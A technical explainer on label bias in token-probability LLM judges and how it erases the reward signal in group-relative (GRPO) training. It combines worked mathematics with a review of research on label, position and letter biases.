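# Label bias in LLM judges scored by token probability, and the loss of reward signal in group-relative training

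## How judges score labels and how group-relative training uses the scores

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or classifies the output of another model. Developers use judges to evaluate finished systems and, increasingly, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model in training (the policy) produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the answers that scored higher. Judges are useful where no program can check an answer, as with medical advice or an essay. This training depends on the judge giving better answers higher scores, and a common failure is that every answer gets the same score.

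For example, a policy writes eight answers to one medical question. For each answer, the judge receives the question, the answer and a criterion, such as "warns that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy", followed by "Does this answer satisfy the criterion?" The judge outputs Yes all eight times, although three of the answers never mention pregnancy, so each answer earns a reward of 1. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight, which is also 1. Every difference is zero, so the policy receives no update from the reward, and the same would happen if the judge output No all eight times.

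### Scoring a label

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before generating each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a written verdict, the judge generates text and a program parses it for a Yes or a No. With a token-probability judge, the judge writes nothing, and the program instead reads the probabilities of the two labels at the position where the answer would begin.

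Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 scattered over openings such as "The" and "Based". The two-label score ignores the remainder:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

The same score has a second form that is easier to reason with. The log-odds are the log-probability of one label minus that of the other:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by P(Yes) gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), the logistic function, usually written σ(Δ). In the example, Δ is log 4, about 1.39, and σ(1.39) is again 0.80. Log-odds of zero correspond to p = 0.5. Log-odds have no upper limit, but p stays below 1, so the same step in log-odds changes p less as p approaches 1. A step from 1 to 2 moves p from 0.73 to 0.88, while a step from 5 to 6 moves it only from 0.993 to 0.998.

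Renormalising over the two labels also hides how much probability the judge put on other tokens. If "Yes" had probability 0.006 and "No" 0.0015, the score would still be 0.80, even with over 99% of the probability on other tokens.

A program can use p as it stands, which gives a soft score, or cut it at one half, which gives a hard verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do both in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their Yes/No judge uses σ(Δ) for the rubric score and a threshold at Δ = 0 for the binary label when they measure accuracy. In the medical example, eight answers with log-odds between 0.4 and 3.0 all become Yes under the threshold, while their soft scores run from 0.60 to 0.95. The hard verdict discards these differences, whether or not they reflect the quality of the answers. There is some evidence that discarding them can make training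 less effective. In the safety training of *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a reward equal to the judge's probability cut the rate of successful attacks on a Qwen policy to about a fifth of its starting value, and binarising the same judge weakened the effect.

The method also works for ratings. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a score from 1 to 5 and read its probabilities for the five digits at the position where the score appears. They rescale these probabilities to sum to one and take the expected rating, Σ k·p(k). If a judge puts 0.1 on 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, the expected rating is 4.2, while the hard rating (the most probable digit) is 4.

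### Where judge-based rewards came from

Label probabilities entered reinforcement learning through AI feedback, the practice of putting a model in the place of human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed a feedback model a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and ended the prompt with "The answer is:". They took the log-probabilities of the two options, normalised them, and used them as targets for training a preference model, which then supplied the reward. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness without human labels. Soft targets led to much better results than targets rounded to 0 and 1. The researchers suspected that this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, in the sense that options given 70% are right about 70% of the time. (When the feedback model reasoned in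 text first, its probabilities ran to nearly 0 or 1, and the researchers clamped them.)

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, similarly used the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", rather than only its choice, because a distribution carries more information. The order of the two responses affected the judge's preference, especially with smaller judges, so they scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant.

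Their second method, direct-RLAIF, is closer to present practice. It drops the preference model and has the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. The probability-weighted rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the reward. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. But with no trained reward model in between, any label bias in the judge passes directly into the reward. Unlike later setups, Lee and colleagues used a separate value model to predict the expected reward, so their policy's updates did not depend only on comparisons among answers to the same prompt.

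Judging has since moved partly away from label probabilities. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" was mostly done with earlier models, and that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before selecting an answer. Over the same period, developers began having judges score answers against rubrics, each a list of criteria written for one prompt. Reinforcement learning had worked well on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and developers wanted something similar for questions without a checkable answer.

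*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion separately, and a formula combines the answers by weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the explicit formula that includes negative weights. A criterion with a positive weight adds that weight when the answer meets it, and a criterion with a negative weight adds the absolute value of its weight when the answer avoids it. The total is then divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric assigns weights of 5 to giving the correct dose, 3 to explaining the mechanism and −2 to recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that gives the correct dose, doesn't explain the mechanism and doesn't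 recommend a dangerous combination scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Yes/No questions like the one in the opening example are therefore common in current training runs. With a rubric of eight criteria and a group of eight answers, the judge must answer 64 of them for each prompt.

### From scores to advantages

The algorithm usually used with these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to estimate the expected reward, and this second model takes up a lot of memory. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the estimate. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, while Liu, Harrington and colleagues sampled eight.

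Each answer's reward then becomes an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The original formula omits it; Lambert's example code uses 0.0001. Consider four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, so the differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4. Their squares average 0.065, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.255. Dividing gives the advantages:

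| Reward | Reward − mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

(Some code divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, the usual correction for small samples, which shrinks all the advantages here by about 13%.)

When one reward covers the whole answer, every token in the answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the last one less probable, with a cap on how much any step can change these probabilities. The third answer, which the judge scored 0.6, does not affect the direction of the update because GRPO measures each score relative to the others in its group. The same score would have given it a large positive advantage if the other answers had scored 0.2.

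The division has a further consequence. Shrink the differences tenfold, to rewards of 0.59, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.52, and the advantages are almost exactly what they were before, because the standard deviation has shrunk tenfold too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to this. Prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail have a low standard deviation, and dividing by it gives them extra weight in training, which the authors call a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

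A = r − group mean

Dr. GRPO also removes a normalisation by answer length. Under Dr. GRPO, the first set of four rewards gives advantages of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4, and the compressed set gives advantages a tenth as large. A judge that gives nearly equal scores to all the answers therefore produces a weak update under Dr. GRPO and a full-strength one under GRPO, whether the small differences reflect quality or noise.

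Dropping the division may not always be right. Lambert points out that the prompts that lose weight include hard ones where only a few sampled answers succeed, and those may be the most instructive in the batch. With one correct answer in eight, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65 and Dr. GRPO gives it 0.875. With four correct in eight, GRPO gives each correct answer 1 and Dr. GRPO gives it 0.5. GRPO therefore gives a rare success much more weight, which is desirable if the reward is accurate but much less so if the one differing reward is a judge's mistake.

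### Dead groups

When all the rewards in a group are equal, both formulas give every response an advantage of zero, because each reward equals the mean and every numerator is therefore zero. Such a group is a dead group, whether the shared reward is 0, 1 or 0.83. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective is then zero for every setting of the policy's parameters, so its gradient is also zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that lead to dead groups zero-variance prompts, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem advantage collapse.

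Dead groups can arise even when the grader is accurate. He et al. trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Under plain GRPO, 28–45% of the groups in a batch had essentially no variation in reward. Some prompts were so hard that every answer was wrong, and others were so easy that every answer was right. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the second kind becomes more common as training goes on, since a better policy earns the maximum reward on more prompts. In all these groups, the answers were equally good or equally bad by the standard the reward was meant to apply, so the equal rewards were correct.

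In the medical example, by contrast, five answers carried the warning and three did not, so there was something to learn, but the judge failed to tell them apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that a reward function that gives most of a group the same score drives the advantages towards zero, however many of the answers were wrong. This holds for every answer in the group only when all the scores match, because GRPO gives a large advantage to a single answer whose score differs from the rest, as in the one-in-eight case. A judge can fail to tell answers apart because the criterion is vague or the answers are too difficult for it to assess. It can also fail because it favours the label "Yes" whatever it reads, and a strong enough preference pushes every answer over the threshold.

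The rewards alone cannot separate these two causes, because both produce eight ones. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports the same problem outside training. Twelve judges scored work by six writers, and the writers' essay scores were within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric, only an answer key, or neither. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell better prose from worse. The paper concludes that deciding between these explanations requires human raters. The distinction matters in training because easier or harder prompts can help when the answers are truly alike, but they help little if the judge would say Yes to the new answers too.

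With a rubric, the failure can be partial and harder to notice. A criterion that receives Yes for all eight answers adds the same amount to all eight rewards, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. The policy still learns about other criteria whose scores vary, but it learns nothing from the reward about the pregnancy warning.

A dead group can still change the policy. GRPO usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* adds this penalty to the loss as a separate term from the reward, with a weight of 0.04. When the advantages are zero, the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference, so a training log can show a non-zero gradient for a prompt on which the judge's scores contributed nothing. The penalty has no effect at the start of training,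 when the policy and the reference are identical, or in runs that set its weight to zero, as He and colleagues do. Many PPO implementations instead subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. If a group-relative method did that, eight identical verdicts could become eight slightly different rewards. The group would no longer be dead, but the differences would reflect only how far the policy had moved from the reference model on each answer.

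## Experiments on why models prefer one label

Researchers have studied the causes of label priors by keeping a model fixed and changing one part of its input at a time. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) divide the causes into those that come from the label words, the prompt around the text, and the text itself. A judge may favour "Yes" because the word is common in its training data, because most examples in its prompt have that label, or because the word usually appears with texts on that subject. Much of this work dates from 2021 to 2024 and used models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, which few developers would now pick as judges. These experiments are still the clearest evidence of the causes, but estimates for current models have to come from newer tests.

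### Examples in the prompt

A prompt often shows the model a few solved examples before the new case. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) varied the labels and order of such examples for GPT-3, using film-review sentences, half positive and half negative. When the prompt gave three Positive examples and then one Negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of the sentences Negative. GPT-3 generally favoured the more frequent label in the prompt (majority-label bias), but here the last example had more influence (recency bias). Reordering four examples could change accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples.

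The bias mostly shifted the model's scores toward one label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a high probability too often, but positive sentences still tended to score higher than negative ones. Raising the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. That threshold is about 0.75 in log-odds, so a fairly small label prior had lowered the accuracy of a classifier that could tell the two classes apart.

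Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, ran a similar test on a judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received a question about a video, a reference answer and another model's answer. Its verdict was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability. They kept the answers the same and changed only the four graded examples in the judge's prompt. Two people graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

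| "Yes" labels among the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Humans rejected 87 of the 200 NExT-QA answers. With three Yes examples, the judge rejected only 21 of those 87 (24%) and wrongly accepted the other 66. It wrongly rejected 7 other answers. Three No examples did not shift the judge toward No to a comparable degree.

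Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards Yes, so examples labelled No must offset this bias before they can lower the acceptance rate. They did not record the log-odds that would test this. Their results fit the explanation poorly, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. The jump also rests on a single set of examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others, and the design does not separate the effect of the number of Yes examples from that of their position. A second comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size. With only one example in the prompt, acceptance was 5.1 points higher on one dataset and 7.4 on the other when that example was labelled Yes.

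A judge can match the human acceptance rate and still be inaccurate. With one Yes and three No examples, the judge accepted almost the same share of NExT-QA answers as the humans, but almost a third of its verdicts were wrong. Its 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

### Label words

Language models assign some words a higher probability than others before reading any input. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 classify texts from a dataset with 14 equally common topics, without giving it solved examples. It predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the labels, how often GPT-3 predicted a word correlated with how often the word appears on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67. This only suggests that word frequency causes the bias, because nobody varied the frequencies and common words may differ from rare ones in other ways.

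A label can also lose probability to other ways of expressing the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't listed. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so an unsuitable option such as "puddle" can score higher.

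To remove the competition, they reversed the questions. They measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason, rather than comparing "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as continuations of "The bar closed because", so the model scored the same string every time. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, although the meaning hardly changed. In the reversed direction, it stayed near −12. Reversal raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring from 69.0% to 73.0% for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3.

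*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition cannot change the winner when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the earlier example, with 0.60 on "Yes" and 0.15 on "No", the gap is 0.45 and only 0.25 lies elsewhere, so competition cannot change the verdict. It can still change the soft score, which would be 0.60 instead of 0.80 if the whole 0.25 belonged to phrases that mean "No". If the two labels together hold less than 1% of the probability, competition could also reverse the verdict.

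Models can also favor shorter labels, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and each extra token lowers it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports". The usual remedy, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, led the model to over-predict longer labels instead. In "Business & Finance", for example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which inflates the average for the whole label.

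Suppose a one-token label has probability 0.20, and a three-token label has token probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.99. The product of the long label's token probabilities is about 0.18, so the short label scores slightly higher. Their geometric mean is about 0.56, so by that measure the long label scores much higher, even though the first tokens of both labels were equally likely. This problem can affect a judge that chooses among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", but not one that chooses between "Yes" and "No", because each of those is normally a single token.

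### The text being judged

Fei and colleagues showed that the vocabulary of a task can bias a model towards a label even when the text makes no sense. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words from a collection of tweets and asked whether the text was neutral or hateful. The model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. It favoured neither label when given random English words, so the words typical of the dataset caused the shift. Random words from film reviews had no such effect.

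They measured this domain-label bias as half the sum, over the labels, of the absolute difference between each label's probabilities under the two kinds of random text. The bias was about 0.45 for the tweets, where zero would mean no effect. Across 24 datasets, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on those with a large bias. More examples did not help GPT-3 on three tweet datasets, where its average macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, was 51.5 with no examples and 48.0 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, did not reliably do better on such tasks either.

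A judge may therefore have different label priors for medical and legal answers. Fei and colleagues give the example of patient descriptions, whose ordinary vocabulary may bias a model towards "sick" over "healthy" because most of them concern people with health problems.

This also makes the label prior harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by replacing the text with "N/A", which GPT-3 rated 61.8% Positive after one example of each label. But "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary, and Fei and colleagues found that it itself leans positive on sentiment tasks. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested a task where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, Google's PaLM 2 leaned towards saying that it did, probably because the two strings match. Judges that compare an answer with a question or a reference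 could have the same problem.

### Option letters

*Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes an experiment in which Llama 2 favored one label because of its letter, B. The 7-billion-parameter chat model classified about 10,000 film-review snippets, half positive and half negative. The prompt offered "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and ended with an open parenthesis so that the next token would be a letter. The experimenters compared the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B". The model got 100% of the positive reviews right and only 15% of the negative ones.

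At least three explanations fitted this result. The model might have favoured positive answers, the option it read last, or the letter B. The experimenters first swapped the labels, which left B last but made it mean Negative, and then changed the order of the options as well.

| Options in printed order | Llama 2's preferred answer |
|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
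| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

In the second row, the model favoured the negative answer, which rules out positivity as the main cause. That result could still reflect a preference for the last option. The third and fourth rows rule this out, because the model chose B even when it was listed first. The model was less confident in these two versions, perhaps because a list that starts with B is unusual.

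The experimenters then relabelled the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Llama 2 now got 75% of the positive and 96% of the negative reviews right, which raised its overall accuracy from about 58% to 86%. A gap of 21 points remained, now in favour of Negative, although the experimenters describe the bias as removed. P and N are the initials of the two answers, so part of the gain may come from the letters being easier to match to the answers.

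In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found letter preferences across 20 models. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. With the questions and the content of the options unchanged, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

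To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 chose the correct answer when that answer was labeled A, B, C or D. The standard deviation of these four rates was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when the letters were shuffled, so that B could label the first or the last option, but fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed and the model wrote out its chosen option. The letters were the main cause of the bias in GPT-3.5. Asking the model to reason first only reduced the standard deviation to 4.5, and telling it to avoid bias increased the spread slightly. Position still mattered for some models. Llama-30B kept a pronounced preference without the letters, and the imbalance grew slightly for two of the Llama 2 models on two of the three benchmarks.

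Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favourite letter among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Even if people who write tests put the correct answer under B more often than chance would, those letter frequencies can't alone explain the pattern. Adding solved examples to the prompt could also change the favourite. Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. A developer therefore can't infer a judge's preference from its model family, or safely assume it will stay the same when the prompt changes.

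### The tendency to say Yes

Ahmad and colleagues report that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found judges that accepted valid outputs at high rates but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Such a judge may favour the word "Yes", which would be a label prior, or it may fail to notice the faults. Reversing the question, so that "No" becomes the favourable answer, can distinguish the two. A judge that merely missed a fault should still give a favourable verdict, whereas one that favours "Yes" should now give an unfavourable one.

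Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, mostly with legal texts. A neutral question asked, for example, whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions required a Yes or No answer to "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models answered "No" to the plain yes/no question between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option, such as "Void", in the neutral question. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that the models favour "No" in English whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

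The first part of this finding counts against a general preference for "Yes", but the second part is doubtful. Under the "disagree" wording, "No" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option of the neutral question. Braun instead compares the number of "No" answers with choices of the second option. In all five models, "No" answers were rarer than choices of the first option. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version and gave the equivalent "No" 1,476 times. The models therefore moved towards the second option under both wordings, even though that meant "No" in one case and "Yes" in the other. A preference for the word "No" would not produce this. One possible cause is that the neutral question always listed the options in the same order, which may have drawn too many answers to the first.

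*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the possible causes more thoroughly, using 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let d be the probability that the model endorses the action when "Yes" means endorsement, minus the probability that it does so when "No" means endorsement. A consistent model has d = 0, and one that always outputs "No" has d = −1.

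Huang measured d with "Yes" printed first and again with "No" printed first. The average of the two values is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d was −0.91 with "Yes" first, and the reported components imply it was −0.49 with "No" first. The average is −0.70, a strong bias towards "No", and half the difference is −0.21, a weaker bias towards whichever option came last.

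The test cannot distinguish a preference for the word "Yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied what each label meant and where it appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had almost no word pull in the first test (−0.03), but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. It tended to affirm the question whether this meant approving or opposing the action. The preference persisted with other sets of labels, so renaming "Yes" and "No" would not fix such a judge.

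Every configuration that Huang tested had at least one measurable bias, though the confidence intervals do not correct for the many comparisons. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, and model size did not predict the pattern either. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at maximum reasoning, but without reasoning it had word, position and label biases. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so a label preference can decide the outcome more easily than it could with a clear factual criterion. The exact figures may therefore not apply to rubric grading. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge favours Yes, or that a recent model has no label preference.

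### Measures of label bias

Accuracy alone can hide a label preference, so Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use two direct measures. BiasScore looks at probabilities. It averages the model's label probabilities over held-out examples, giving each correct class equal weight, and compares the result with an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |average p(y) − 1/K|

K is the number of labels, and the sum runs over all of them. If a Yes/No judge gives "Yes" an average probability of 0.9 on answers whose correct label is "Yes" and 0.5 on answers whose correct label is "No", the overall average is 0.7 and the BiasScore is 0.2.

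The second measure, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), looks at verdicts. It measures how far the accuracy on each class lies from the overall accuracy:

RSD = √(average of (class accuracy − overall accuracy)²) / overall accuracy

In the Llama 2 experiment, the accuracies of 100% and 15% average 57.5%, and each lies 42.5 points from that average. The RSD is therefore 42.5 / 57.5, or about 0.74. With the letters P and N, it falls to about 0.12.

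BiasScore and RSD can differ widely for the same judge. A judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 for every answer has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its verdict is always Yes, so on a balanced test it gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, which gives an RSD of 1. A judge with a probability of exactly 0.5 every time would have a BiasScore of zero and still be useless. Both measures require examples with known correct labels.

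Reif and Schwartz measured RSD and BiasScore for ten versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon on 279 classification tasks. With two examples or none in the prompt, the Llama 2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6, and those without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) reached about 0.9. Eight examples lowered RSD to around 0.4, and more examples reduced it little further. BiasScore fell from as much as 0.25 without examples to about 0.05 in the best case.

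Instruction tuning and larger model size both lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. Verdicts became more even across classes, while the probabilities often moved further from an even split. Balanced verdicts therefore don't guarantee that the probabilities are balanced too, which matters when soft scores are used as rewards. Some bias remained after every correction that Reif and Schwartz tried.

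### Inside the model

A language model adds the outputs of many components before it predicts a token. These components include attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward vectors, which are fixed directions added in amounts that depend on the input. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for components of Llama 2 that favour the same label whatever the text. They used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into scores for output words.

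In the 7-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward vectors gave "positive" a higher total score than "negative", and the model predicted "positive" more often. The score gap and the imbalance in predictions were both larger for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", the negative label had the higher score and was predicted more often. One attention head attended mainly to the last example in the prompt, even when the examples were reversed, and another favoured the first option in multiple-choice questions. This evidence shows only that the internal scores and the predictions are correlated. A component can carry a signal without having much effect on the final answer.

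Zhou, Feng and colleagues then switched off the components whose contribution favoured one label and barely changed between inputs. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 67.07% to 70.46% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 72.54% to 75.51% for the 13-billion-parameter model. On film-review sentiment, the smaller model improved from 87.2% to 94.5%. Switching off one fixed set of heads across six datasets achieved most of the gain from choosing components separately for each dataset, which suggests that some components affect many tasks. These results are causal evidence that the components harmed accuracy, but less direct evidence that they caused the label preference, because the main results don't show how much of the preference remained.

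More recent work on option letters uses activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) proposes that a model first selects an option by its content and then binds it to a letter. When the experimenters permuted the contents, patching the state just after an option had much more effect if they matched options by content rather than by letter. This is causal evidence that the state carries the option's content. If selection and binding are separate steps, a model could select the right content and still output the wrong letter, but the patching test did not measure a constant preference for one letter.

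*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies attention heads that read a letter suggested elsewhere in the prompt. In 76 cases where a suggested answer had changed the model's choice, the experimenters replaced the output of three such heads with their output from a run without the suggestion. This reversed the change in 17 cases (22%), so these heads caused part of the effect and other components must account for the rest. Models that had received only pretraining contained heads with a similar attention pattern, but the experimenters did not replace the output of single heads in those models, so that evidence is correlational. The experiment tested only letters suggested in the prompt, and a judge that favours B or "Yes" without a suggestion may do so through different components.

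## The mathematics of when a label preference removes the training signal

A strong label preference can leave training untouched, and a mild one can stop it. Which of these happens depends on how the program turns the judge's log-odds into a reward. For answer i in a group, write the log-odds as

Δ_i = b + e_i

where b is the label prior, which is the same for every answer in the group, and e_i is the part that depends on the answer. A positive b favours "Yes" and a negative b favours "No". Assume for now that a better answer has a higher e_i.

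One group's scores alone do not determine b, because adding 1 to b and subtracting 1 from every e_i gives the same log-odds. In the examples below, the e_i average zero, so b is the log-odds of an average answer.

### Four rewards from one set of log-odds

The table compares four possible rewards for a group of four answers with e = (−1, −0.3, 0.3, 1): the log-odds, the hard verdict, the probability p, and log P(Yes). It gives the within-group spread of each reward for a judge with no label prior, a strong Yes prior and a strong No prior. The figures were calculated for this report from the definitions, assuming that the two labels share all the probability.

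| Reward | b = 0 | b = +6 | b = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hard verdict | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability p | 0.17 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| log P(Yes) | 0.37 | 0.0022 | 0.74 |

With log-odds as the reward, b cancels exactly. The group mean also contains b, so subtracting the mean removes it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove the general version for GRPO: adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the differences from the mean nor the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. (Their paper introduces TraceLift, a method for training a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then uses.)

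The hard verdict is Yes whenever b + e_i is above zero. At b = 0 the judge accepts two answers and rejects two. Once b passes 1, even the worst answer has positive log-odds, so every verdict is Yes and the group gives no training signal. The same happens below −1, where every verdict is No. A prior of 1.1 therefore removes as much signal here as a prior of 6, even though it gives a middling answer only a 0.75 probability of Yes.

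As b grows, differences in p shrink more gradually than differences in the hard verdict. The slope of the logistic function is p(1−p), so a small difference in log-odds becomes a difference in p about p(1−p) times as large. That factor is 0.25 at b = 0 and about 0.0025 at b = 6. The four probabilities at b = 6 are 0.9933, 0.9967, 0.9982 and 0.9991, and their spread is 78 times smaller than at b = 0. At b = 2, where the hard verdict is already useless, p still has about half its original spread.

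For log P(Yes), the slope is 1−p, so a Yes preference and a No preference affect the reward differently. Under a strong Yes prior, P(Yes) is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero for every answer. Under a strong No prior, P(No) is close to 1, so log P(Yes) almost equals the log-odds and b almost cancels.

Probability on other tokens also distorts this reward. If the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" drops from 0.99 to 0.60, log P(Yes) falls by 0.50 even when the log-odds stay the same. With b = 6, that is over 200 times the spread that the answers produce. The reward could then mostly reflect whether an answer made the judge more likely to start with a word such as "The".

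### What the division restores

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the shrinkage. The next table gives the resulting advantages, with ε omitted.

| Reward | e = −1 | e = −0.3 | e = 0.3 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, any b | −1.35 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| Probability, b = 0 | −1.35 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| Probability, b = +6 | −1.59 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
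| Probability, b = −6 | −1.04 | −0.62 | 0.06 | 1.59 |

The 78-fold loss is gone, but the label prior still changes the relative spacing of the scores. A Yes prior compresses the differences among the better answers, so the worst answer stands out and the policy mainly learns to avoid it. A No prior compresses the differences among the worse answers, which makes the best answer stand out.

Making the prior stronger hardly changes this. When b is large, 1−p is approximately exp(−b) × exp(−e_i). The first factor is the same for all the answers, so the division cancels it. In exact arithmetic, then, a soft score close to 1 does not by itself remove GRPO's training signal.

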